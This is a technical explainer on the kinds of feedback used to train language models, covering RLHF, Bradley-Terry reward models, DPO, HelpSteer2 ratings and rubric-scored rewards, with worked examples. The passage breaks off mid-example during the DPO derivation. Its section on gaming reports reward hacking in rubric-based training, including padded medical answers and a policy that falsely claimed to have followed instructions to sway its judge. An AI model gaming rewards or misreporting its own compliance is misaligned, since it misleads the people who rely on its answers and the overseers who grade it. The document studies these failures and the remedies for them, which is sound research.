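# Six kinds of feedback for training language models: point-wise, pair-wise, list-wise, binary, step-wise and token-wise

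## What is judged, and in what form

In the training of large language models, feedback means judgements of text that a model has written, in a form that a training algorithm can use to compute an update. The judge may be a person, another model, or a program that checks an answer. Feedback is point-wise if the judge scores one response, pair-wise if the judge chooses between two, list-wise if the judge ranks several, binary if the judge gives a yes or no, step-wise if the judge marks each step of a chain of reasoning, and token-wise if the judge gives each token a number. Developers collect feedback after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from very large collections. Skill at prediction does not by itself make a model follow instructions or do arithmetic correctly.

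### How a model writes, and how judgements change it

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. Given a prompt $x$, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, until it draws a token that marks the end. The response $y$ is the whole sequence $y_1, \dots, y_T$, and its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

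$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $y_{<t}$ denotes the tokens before position $t$, and $\pi$ denotes the policy, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. The action here is the next token. Because the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, all six kinds of feedback can make a response more or less likely only by changing the probabilities of particular tokens in it, however coarse the judgement.

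The classic way to use judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good example answers. The fine-tuned model then writes several responses to each of many prompts, and annotators judge them, typically by choosing the better of two. Next, the developers fit a reward model to these judgements. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual construction, in which a small layer added to a language model takes the model's internal state at the last token and outputs one number, the response's score. The Bradley-Terry model links these scores to the annotators' choices by converting the difference between two responses' scores into the probability that one is preferred to the other. The reward model can then score responses that no annotator has seen.

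In the last stage the policy writes fresh responses, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score without moving too far from where it started. The objective is

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}} \Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

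The symbols mean the following:

- $\theta$ is the set of adjustable numbers inside the policy $\pi_\theta$.
- $\mathcal{D}$ is the collection of prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average, over prompts on the outside and over the policy's own responses on the inside.
- $r_\phi(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for response $y$ to prompt $x$. Its parameters $\phi$ normally stay fixed during this stage.
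- $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this training.
- $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of $\log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ over the policy's responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they part.
- $\beta$ is the price of parting.

The penalty is used because a reward model only approximates the annotators' judgments and can be badly wrong about text unlike its training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that without the penalty, models in reinforcement learning often end up producing nonsense.

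A small sum makes the effect of $\beta$ visible. Pens cost 2 euros for 3, and the prompt asks for the price of 12. Suppose the model can give three responses:

- **Response A:** "12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8"
- **Response B:** "12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 6"
- **Response C:** "8 euros"

The objective has an exact solution, in which the best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward:

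$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

$Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the reference model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20, and the reward is 1 for a right final answer (A and C) and 0 for a wrong one (B). With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives them with probabilities of about 0.44, 0.27 and 0.29. With $\beta = 0.25$, a much weaker penalty, the probabilities are about 0.59, 0.02 and 0.39, so the policy rarely gives the wrong answer.

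Training leaves the ratio of A to C at 3 to 2, though, at any value of $\beta$. Both responses get the same reward, so this objective doesn't favour the one with the working. The choice among the six kinds of feedback begins to matter when a developer wants the working, because somebody then has to collect feedback that distinguishes A from C.

### The six kinds on one sum

The list of six comes from Xiao and colleagues' paper on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method that optimizes the objective above directly from pairs of responses, without a separate reward model. They name point-wise and pair-wise feedback as the signals that RLHF and DPO already use, and list-wise, binary, step-wise and token-wise feedback as forms that other researchers have tried. The list ends with "etc" because it covers forms that were in use and was never meant as a complete classification.

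| Kind | Object judged | What the judge writes down | Typical source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-wise | One response on its own | A score, such as 1 to 5 | Annotators with a rating scale; a language model acting as judge; a reward model |
| Pair-wise | Two responses to the same prompt | Which is better, sometimes by how much | Annotators; a language model acting as judge; upvotes on question-and-answer sites |
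| List-wise | Three or more responses to the same prompt | An order from best to worst | Annotators; a reward model whose scores give the order |
| Binary | One response on its own | Yes or no | Users' thumbs up or down; annotators' safety labels; a program that checks answers |
| Step-wise | Each step of the reasoning | A label or score per step | Annotators who read the working; estimates from many sampled continuations |
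| Token-wise | Each token of the response | A score or weight per token | Corrections to a response; another model's token probabilities |

On the pen question, an annotator using a five-point scale might give response A a 5, C a 4 and B a 2. These point-wise scores put the three responses on a common scale, but they depend on what the annotator thinks a 4 means, and another annotator may disagree.

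In pair-wise feedback, annotators choose the better of two answers instead of rating each on a scale. Choosing between A and B is easy because B is wrong. A and C are both right, so the choice depends on taste. An annotator who likes to see working picks A, and one in a hurry picks C. If the form doesn't allow ties, a near-indifferent choice is recorded in the same way as the choice of a right answer over a wrong one.

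A list-wise judgement might rank three responses as A, then C, then B. This ranking contains three pairs (A over C, A over B, C over B), so it is an efficient thing to ask for. It does not show that B is wrong, or that the drop from C to B is larger than the drop from A to C. *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) notes that comparisons in general leave out both the degree of the preference and the reasons for it.

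Binary feedback on correctness is yes for A, no for B and yes for C. These labels show that B is wrong but, as in the calculation above, they don't distinguish A from C.

Step-wise feedback marks both steps of A as right, and marks B's first step as right and its second as wrong. This is the first format in which B gets credit for dividing 12 by 3. Response C doesn't fit the format well because it shows no working, so an annotator can only treat the bare answer as a single step or skip it.

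Token-wise feedback would naturally give the final "6" in B a score of minus one and every other token a zero, because B is identical to A up to that digit. Few real responses have errors that are so easy to locate. If an essay's second paragraph is misleading, it may be hard to say which tokens are at fault.

### Extent and form

The six names describe two different properties of feedback. "Step-wise" and "token-wise" describe its extent, or how much text one judgement covers. "Point-wise", "pair-wise", "list-wise" and "binary" describe its form, which is respectively a score, a comparison, an ordering, or a yes or no. The names for form don't specify the extent, which people generally take to be the whole response. Since the two properties are separate, nearly any form can be combined with any extent.

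| Form | Whole response | Step | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | B gets 2 out of 5 | B's second step gets 0.1 out of 1 | The "6" in B gets −0.9 |
| Yes or no | B is wrong | B's steps are right, wrong | The "6" in B is wrong |
| Pair or list | A is better than B | After "12/3 = 4", the step "4 × 2 = 8" is better than "4 × 2 = 6" | After "4 × 2 =", the token "8" is better than "6" |

Most of what people call step-wise feedback is a yes-or-no label on each step. Pairs of steps are also used for training. Step-DPO, as Xiao and colleagues describe it, finds the first wrong step in a flawed solution, keeps the correct steps before it, and trains the model to prefer a correct continuation to the wrong one. The entry in the bottom row is a pair of this kind for the pen question.

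Developers also attach more than one judgement to the same responses, and Jiang and colleagues give several examples. For Llama 2, its 2023 family of models, Meta recorded how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other. In the Safe RLHF project, annotators judged which of two responses was better and, separately, whether each was harmless. The separate label matters because the better of two responses can still be harmful.

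The choice of form involves a trade-off between ease and information. Jiang and colleagues regard comparisons as natural for people to give but low in information, and judgements of a single response as richer but harder to collect. That seems right for scores but less convincing for binary labels, which are about as easy to give as any feedback could be and carry less information than a five-point score. Jiang and colleagues place binary labels on the border between qualitative and numerical feedback.

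Extent has a different trade-off. Finer judgements help with credit assignment, the problem of working out which parts of a response earned its reward, but they require more labels. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025) note in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* that step-level methods need a rule for dividing a response into steps, and that improving single steps can make the whole less coherent. They also warn of noise at the token level, where a mistake about one token can affect the entire sequence. Rewarding good steps could also be a problem when the user wants only the price, because it would rank Response C, which gets to 8 euros with no visible steps, below A.

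Annotators and models also write criticisms in ordinary language, such as "the second multiplication is wrong". This form of feedback is common but does not fit in the grid, and Jiang and colleagues count it as a separate format. A written criticism can contain more information than any of the six kinds, but a training loss can use it only after it has been converted into numbers, labels or a better response to imitate.

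### Three places where the grain can change

Even with extent and form kept apart, a phrase like "a token-wise method" is ambiguous, because a judgement passes through up to three stages and its extent can differ at each. The annotator marks the text, the reward model (if there is one) outputs a reward, and the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the policy, spreads a signal over the tokens.

At the optimiser everything becomes token-wise. Gao, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified View of Preference Learning for Large Language Models*, write the update of very different methods in one shape:

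$$\nabla_\theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make token $y_t$ more likely at its position. The size of the coefficient $\delta_t$ sets how far to move, and its sign sets whether the token becomes more or less likely. Feedback of any kind affects training through these coefficients. A method that discards bad responses, for example, in effect sets their coefficients to zero.

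Suppose the only feedback is binary, and the optimiser gives every token of A a coefficient of +1 and every token of B a coefficient of −1. Training on B alone would make "12/3 = 4" less likely, although that step is correct. If A and B are in the same batch and have the same length, the updates on their shared tokens are equal and opposite, so they cancel. The remaining update makes "8" more likely and "6" less likely. Feedback on whole responses can therefore single out the wrong token, provided the model has written enough near-duplicates that differ in the right place. With long responses that rarely overlap, the updates cancel only on average, and the effect may take a great many samples to show.

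The form of feedback changes during ordinary RLHF. The annotator compares two responses, which is pair-wise feedback. The reward model gives one response a single score, which is point-wise. The usual optimiser, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), then uses another model, the critic, to predict from each position how much reward is still to come. PPO sets the coefficients by comparing the actual reward with those predictions. The feedback is token-wise at this stage because tokens within one response can receive different coefficients.

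In an outcome reward model, the change comes earlier. The model learns from labels of right and wrong final answers, and Lambert describes a standard version that outputs a probability of success at every token. Annotators don't judge the individual tokens. The training code copies the label of the whole response onto each of them, so "12/3 = 4" is labelled 1 in response A and 0 in response B. Because the same text appears under both labels, the model's best prediction is their average, here 0.5, and it can move towards 1 or 0 only at the last digit. The output at each token therefore estimates how often responses that begin this way reach the right answer. It doesn't check the reasoning, since every token of faulty working is labelled 1 if two errors cancel out and the final answer is right.

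Other methods train token-wise on pair-wise data, so annotators judge only whole responses. Liu and colleagues describe three of these methods. TDPO restrains the policy's drift from the reference model at each token. TIS-DPO weights each token, estimating the weight from the difference between the probabilities that two contrasting models assign to it. RTO uses DPO to extract a reward for each token from the pairs, then runs PPO on those rewards.

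*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) calls it "ill-posed" to train at the level of tokens or steps on yes-or-no labels for whole outcomes, unless the method adds further approximations. Pairs call for the same caution. A choice of A over B does not show that the fault lies in the last digit, so a weight on that digit must come from another source, such as the two contrasting models in TIS-DPO, and is only as reliable as that source. Such methods can still be useful, but a developer who reads "token-wise" in a title should check who or what judged the tokens.

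Song points out that detail can also be lost when a judge assesses each step but training then combines the assessments into one number. Response B, with one right step and one wrong one, would average 0.5. A response that got the first step wrong and then multiplied correctly would also average 0.5, so the optimiser would receive the same signal for both.

### Other ways to divide the field

Later surveys mostly separate extent from form, as the grid above does. Liu and colleagues list point-wise, pair-wise and list-wise under "feedback", with binary labels as a variety of point-wise feedback. They put token, step, sentence and turn under a separate heading, "granularity". Their "sentence level" means the complete response, not a single sentence. The turn level, which is one exchange within a longer conversation, is not among the six kinds, though it matters for chatbots and for models that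 use tools over many exchanges. Liu and colleagues also object that Xiao and colleagues break up the connections between methods by sorting papers under separate research questions.

Song instead divides the field by stages of work. Extent belongs to the evaluation stage, where a judge looks at an outcome, a step or an "atomic" unit such as a sentence, a span or a token. Form belongs to a later stage, "preference instantiation", where developers turn the judgements into point-wise, pair-wise or group-wise training data. For example, if a judge rates A and B separately, the developer can turn the two scores into a pair by keeping only the fact that A scored higher.

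The surveys can agree on how a method works and still classify it differently. RAFT samples several responses, scores each with a reward model, and fine-tunes the policy on the best. Xiao and colleagues classify it as list-wise because it picks from a list. Gao and colleagues classify algorithms by the data each update needs, which makes RAFT point-wise, since the policy learns from one response at a time. Liu and colleagues classify RLHF as point-wise because the policy receives scores, even though the annotators may never have assigned any.

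## Point-wise feedback: HelpSteer2's ratings and rubric scores

People supplied the point-wise scores in HelpSteer2, a dataset NVIDIA released in 2024 for training reward models. Since 2025, language models have commonly done the scoring, guided by a written list of criteria.

### Five ratings for each response

For *HelpSteer2*, Wang, Dong and colleagues took over 95% of their prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people post their conversations with ChatGPT. They threw away ChatGPT's answers and collected two new responses to each prompt, mostly from NVIDIA's own models. They also removed prompts that were not in English or that contained code, because their annotators weren't qualified to judge them. The finished dataset has 10,681 prompts and 21,362 responses.

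About 1,000 annotators in the United States, hired through the data company Scale AI, rated the responses on five attributes, each from 0 to 4. In a worked example from the annotation guidelines, the prompt quotes a short paragraph about a pop song and asks whether it contains any religious comments, yes or no. One response is "No" and the other is "There are no religious comments in the paragraph."

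| Attribute | What a 4 means | "No" | Full sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | Extremely helpful and in the spirit of the prompt | 4 | 3 |
| Correctness | Accurate, with nothing necessary missing | 4 | 4 |
| Coherence | Perfectly clear and consistent | 4 | 4 |
| Complexity | An expert could have written it | 0 | 1 |
| Verbosity | Very long or wordy for what the prompt asks | 0 | 2 |

Complexity and verbosity describe the style of a response, and the right amount of each depends on the prompt, so a higher rating is not always better. The full sentence loses a point for helpfulness, presumably because the user asked for a yes or a no.

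At least three annotators rated each response. If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more annotators rated it. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed best, then dropped any prompt where the helpfulness ratings of either response still differed by more than 2 points. In all, they and Scale AI excluded about half of the annotations.

HelpSteer2 measures agreement between annotators with a weighted form of Cohen's kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. For helpfulness, kappa was 0.465 in the initial collection. Clearer guidelines and the removal of unreliable annotators raised it to 0.706. The final filter raised it to 0.791, partly because it discarded ratings that disagreed. Kappa for correctness ended at 0.793, but coherence and complexity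 reached only about 0.43.

### A reward model that predicts ratings

Wang and colleagues used the ratings to train a regression reward model, which predicts the numbers that annotators would give. It is built like the usual RLHF reward model, except that the added linear layer turns the language model's internal state at the last token, the vector $h$, into five predicted ratings instead of one score:

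$$\hat{s} = W h + b, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\left(\hat{s}_k - s_k\right)^2$$

$W$ and $b$ are the layer's adjustable numbers, $s_k$ is the annotators' rating on attribute $k$, and the loss $\mathcal{L}$ is the average squared error.

If the model predicts (3.4, 3.8, 3.9, 0.8, 1.0) for the full-sentence response above, which has ratings (3, 4, 4, 1, 2), the errors are 0.4, −0.2, −0.1, −0.2 and −1.0. The squares sum to 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 1.00 = 1.25, and the loss is their mean, 0.25. Four fifths of it comes from verbosity, so the update mostly raises the verbosity prediction for responses like this one.

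Squared error treats the ratings as evenly spaced, so the step from 0 to 1 counts the same as the step from 3 to 4. For a response rated 4, the penalty for predicting 2 is four times the penalty for predicting 3. Annotators may not use the scale this evenly. Still, the largest of these reward models picked the better response in 92.0% of the pairs in RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, which was the top score in June 2024.

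### How a score reaches the policy

Reinforcement learning needs one number, so Wang and colleagues combined three of the predicted ratings into a "goodness" score:

$$0.65 \times \text{helpfulness} + 0.8 \times \text{correctness} + 0.45 \times \text{coherence}$$

If the model predicted the annotators' ratings exactly, "No" would get a goodness score of 7.60 and the full sentence 6.95. The reward for PPO was this score minus the mean score of the HelpSteer2 responses, divided by the standard deviation. The average ratings in the dataset correspond to a goodness score of about 5.9, so both answers would earn a positive reward.

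Developers can also use ratings to train the policy in other ways. For DPO, Wang and colleagues turned each pair of rated responses into a preference for the more helpful one, which keeps only the order of the ratings. (NVIDIA later released direct preference labels on the same responses.) SteerLM, an earlier NVIDIA method, uses the rating values by training the policy to write responses that match requested ratings, so a developer can ask for a helpfulness of 4 and a verbosity of 2.

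The values of ratings matter because they refer to a fixed standard. In the Bradley-Terry model, only the difference between two scores affects the predicted preference. If a reward model trained on comparisons scores two answers to the pen question at 5 and 3, adding 100 to both changes none of its predictions for that prompt. A developer therefore can't tell from the comparisons whether a 5 on one prompt is better than a 3 on another. Comparisons also produce a winner when both responses are bad, whereas annotators can rate both 0. With ratings, a developer can search a collection for responses rated 3 or more, or for prompts on which the model always fails.

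This advantage matters more for selecting data than for the final optimisation. In the KL-penalised objective, adding a constant to every reward for one prompt leaves the best policy unchanged, because the normalising constant $Z(x)$ cancels it. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common alternative to PPO, removes the constant by sampling a group of responses to each prompt and comparing each response's reward with the group's average.

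### Rubrics scored by a model

A single rating for helpfulness leaves the judge to decide what counts as helpful. A rubric breaks the judgement into written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, that a language model can check. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026) describes rubrics as increasingly the default for training on open-ended tasks, such as clinical advice, where no program can check the answer.

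Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give an example from medicine. The prompt describes a 65 kg patient with dangerously acidic blood and asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full deficit of 780 milliequivalents (mEq) but recommends giving only about 150 at first. From this answer a language model wrote seven criteria. A judge model gives each criterion a yes or no, $c_j = 1$ or $0$, and the reward is the share of the total weight that the response earns:

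$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

In their experiments, Gunjal and colleagues set the weights $w_j$ to 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall. Suppose Response D recommends 600 mEq but does everything else well. Response E recommends about 150 mEq and briefly explains why, but shows no calculation.

| Criterion | Weight | D | E |
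|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why to correct only part of the deficit at first | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Shows the steps of the calculation | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Uses the patient's weight and blood values | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Interprets the base deficit | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| Warns of the risk of correcting too fast | 0.9 | Yes | Yes |
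| **Reward** | 5.3 in total | 4.3/5.3 = 0.81 | 2.6/5.3 = 0.49 |

D earns far more than E, although it would give the patient four times the recommended dose.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried a version without this arithmetic, in which the judge reads the whole rubric and gives one rating from 1 to 10. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The baseline was trained on the same judge's 1-to-10 ratings without a rubric. Rubric-guided ratings gave the best results overall, beating the baseline by up to 31% in relative terms on HealthBench, a set of clinical conversations with physician-written criteria, and by up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test.

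A smaller experiment suggests that much of the gain came from the reference answers. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, a policy trained on plain ratings scored 23.9%. Showing the judge a reference answer, with no rubric, raised this to 31.7%, and using rubrics written from reference answers raised it to 35.9%. Rubrics written without a reference answer reached only 32.0%. The hand-set importance labels made little difference. In another comparison, a policy trained without them scored 38.8%, against 37.2% with them. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final policies in the main experiment, so some of the improvement may be specific to that judge.

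### ReVeR: preferences that train the rubric writer

Comparisons can help to produce a point-wise reward. ReVeR, which Liu and Wang (2026) present in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, has one model that writes a rubric from the prompt alone and another that scores each response separately. The rubric contains hard rules, scored 0 or 1, and principles, scored from 0 to 100. If a response satisfies $n$ hard rules and its average score on the principles is $\bar{p}$, its total is

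$$S = n + \frac{\bar{p}}{101}$$

The second term is always below 1, so a high score on the principles can't make up for breaking a hard rule. In the pen question, suppose the hard rule is that the final price is 8 euros and the only principle is clear working. If A, B and C score 95, 90 and 20 for their working, their totals are 1.94, 0.89 and 1.20. A, which has correct working, ranks first, and B, which has the wrong answer, ranks last.

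A stronger model generated the training data by writing a rubric for each prompt and scoring two responses separately, without seeing which one the dataset marked as preferred. Liu and Wang kept the 30,310 of 41,388 examples in which the preferred response scored higher, and trained the rubric writer and the judge to imitate them. They then trained a second version of the rubric writer by reinforcement learning on HelpSteer2 pairs. It received a reward of 1 whenever its rubric led the judge to score the preferred response higher. Although preferences are used to train the rubric writer, the policy still receives a separate score for each response.

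Training a 7-billion-parameter policy on these scores with GRPO raised its average on instruction-following and chat benchmarks from 53.9 to 57.4. Training with rewards from two larger rubric models that compare responses in pairs gave averages of 55.1 and 51.8. ReVeR's reinforcement learning stage raised its accuracy at predicting preferences from 68.1% to 69.1%, but its rubrics then matched those of human experts less well. The rubric writer received no reward for ties, so it learned to write fewer hard rules and more graded principles, which separate responses that would otherwise tie.

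### Uneven scales and bunched scores

HelpSteer2's initial agreement figures support the old objection that annotators use rating scales differently. Besides filtering, Wang and colleagues had each annotator rate the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which they found gave better-calibrated scores. The ratings are therefore less independent than "point-wise" implies. Rubrics are another way to address the objection, because it is easier to agree on whether a response recommends 150 mEq than on whether it is "mostly helpful". Gunjal and colleagues found that judge models of every size were better at picking out the preferred response when given rubrics, and that small judges improved most.

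Scores also bunch together. The average coherence rating in HelpSteer2 is 3.64 out of 4, which leaves little room to distinguish good responses. When Wang and colleagues made pairs for DPO, they had to discard roughly 29% of the training prompts because both responses had the same helpfulness rating. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that counting satisfied yes-or-no criteria also produces many ties. In GRPO, the policy learns nothing from a group of tied responses because none is above the average. Graded scores help, and so does averaging several judgements of each response. Averaging five raised ReVeR's accuracy from 69.1% to 73.8%.

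### Hidden trade-offs and gaming

A single score can also hide that a response did well on one quality by doing worse on another, as with Response D. HelpSteer2 keeps five separate ratings, but someone must still choose how to weight them when combining them. For the goodness score, Wang and colleagues chose the weights that best separated good responses from bad ones on RewardBench, so the trade-off between correctness and helpfulness was based on that benchmark.

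Criteria with equal weights can still affect the reward unequally. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* shows that the gap between a judge's scores for satisfied and unsatisfied criteria varies from one criterion to another. If the judge gives 0.9 when one criterion is satisfied and 0.1 when it isn't, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another with the same weight, satisfying the first adds four times as much to the reward.

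Training makes these weaknesses worse, because a policy learns whatever raises its reward. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies with a weak or a strong judge and checked the judges' verdicts against those of three frontier models. With the weak judge in medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training, while with the strong judge it stayed between 15% and 21%.

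A better judge solved only part of the problem. The three frontier models chose the strong-judge medical policy over the original model on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but chose the original on 78.4% without it. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and much less concise. It is easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it could go wrong, and Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria that require a response to contain something. They suggest that this encouraged padding.

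*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes more of the problem to adding up the criteria. In its main medical experiment, training a small model on rubric rewards raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. Its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria written by physicians, which mostly concern whether the answer gets the key decision right. The trained model answered "My baby has a fever" with more than 10,000 characters and failed both physician criteria for the case. A language model applied all these criteria, so the figures don't measure clinical benefit directly. The damage also varied by field. In creative and other writing, judges without a rubric almost always preferred the trained model.

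The researchers then grouped the same criteria, unchanged, and gave credit for a group only if the response met every criterion in it. This recovered about a third of the loss. Their full method, ProRubric, adds a condition to each group that cancels its credit, such as delaying urgent care. It reached 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Adding up criteria evidently causes part of the loss, but most of it has some other cause, plausibly the missing penalties that Mahmoud and colleagues describe.

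Several other remedies are in use:

- *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if a response clearly fails any essential criterion. Under this rule Response D would earn nothing, but neither would E, because the rubric also counts the formula as essential.
- *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each training step, so that the policy never optimises against quite the same rubric twice.
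- *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training starts.
- ReVeR's judge runs short programs to check things like word counts. Liu and Wang found that a policy trained with a competing judge, which only read the text, had learned to vouch for itself. It explicitly claimed to have followed the instructions in 56 of 541 test responses, against 1 for the original model. Such a claim can't change a count made by a program.

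### When developers choose ratings

Ratings suit developers who need to know how good a response is, not only whether it beats another. They are useful for filtering a large collection of responses, judging a response when there is no other to compare it with, and controlling qualities such as length and correctness separately. They work best when annotators have time to learn a common scale. If that is impractical, comparisons are usually easier to collect.

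Rubrics make sense when experts can describe a good answer but no program can check it. Using them in reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. Rezaei and colleagues estimate that one GRPO run on 12,519 medical prompts requires about a million calls to the judge. If a program can check the answer, a yes-or-no score takes less computation.

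## Pair-wise feedback: summary comparisons and Direct Preference Optimization

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They had people choose the better of two summaries, trained a reward model on these choices, and then optimised the policy against it with PPO. This became the standard pattern for RLHF.

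### Choosing between summaries

Annotators first read each summary without the post and wrote down what they took it to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are hard to notice after reading the original. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. In one post, a 20-year-old man asks for advice about a first date at the beach. A model trained only to imitate human summaries left out that this was his first ever date, while a model trained on comparisons included this and also mentioned that he was nervous and would be cycling there.

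The dataset has 64,832 comparisons between summaries, which came from successive versions of the policy, baseline models and the people who wrote the posts. On one subset, annotators agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time. Much of the disagreement was therefore probably due to summaries being close in quality. Taking the majority view of three annotators made the labels more reliable, but Stiennon and colleagues usually collected one label per pair so that they could label more pairs.

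People preferred summaries from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on comparisons to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger trained only by imitation, the figure was 43%. Some of the gain came from longer summaries. Controlling for length lowered the results of the models trained on comparisons by about 5 points, though people still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter version about 65% of the time.

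The reward model favoured longer summaries. When annotators improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, while the larger reward model preferred it only 62.6% of the time. Optimising too strongly against an earlier reward model also made the summaries worse, and eventually its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences.

### The Bradley-Terry model

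The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model of paired comparisons in 1952, and it has since become a standard way to rank sports teams. It assumes that each response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of an annotator preferring $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

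If the scores are 2.0 and 1.0, the probability is $7.39/(7.39 + 2.72)$, or about 0.73. A gap of 3 would make it 0.95. To fit the scores, the training code minimises the negative log-probability of the choices that annotators actually made:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Here $y_w$ is the winner and $y_l$ the loser. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose the first response and 1.31 if the annotator chose the second. Each update raises the winner's score and lowers the loser's, and the update is larger the less likely the choice was under the current scores.

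Adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction, because a common factor cancels from the fraction, so the comparisons don't determine the overall level of the scores. Stiennon and colleagues shifted their reward model's scores after training so that the human-written summaries averaged zero, but this was only a convention.

### DPO: training the policy directly on pairs

RLHF with PPO needs a reward model, usually a critic, and fresh samples from the policy throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that a developer can skip all three and train the policy on preference pairs with a single loss. Deriving this loss takes four steps.

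**1. Start from the best policy.** The KL-penalised objective has the exact solution given earlier:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

This is hard to use directly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

**2. Solve for the reward.** Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

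The reward of a response is now the log of the ratio of its probability under the best policy to its probability under the reference model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt.

**3. Substitute into Bradley-Terry.** Both responses answer the same prompt, so $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same for each and cancels:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

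**4. Fit the policy.** Replace the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$. Each response then has an implicit reward, $\hat r(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y \mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$, and training minimises the negative log-probability of the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w) - \hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

This is the Bradley-Terry loss with the implicit reward in place of a reward model's score. Under mild assumptions, rewards of this form can represent any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

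In the pen question, an annotator prefers A ("12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 8") to B ("12/3 = 4, 4 × 2 = 6"). The reference model gives A and B probabilities of 0.30 and 0.50, as before. Suppose $\beta = 1$ and the trained model gives them probabilities of 0.48 and 0.08.

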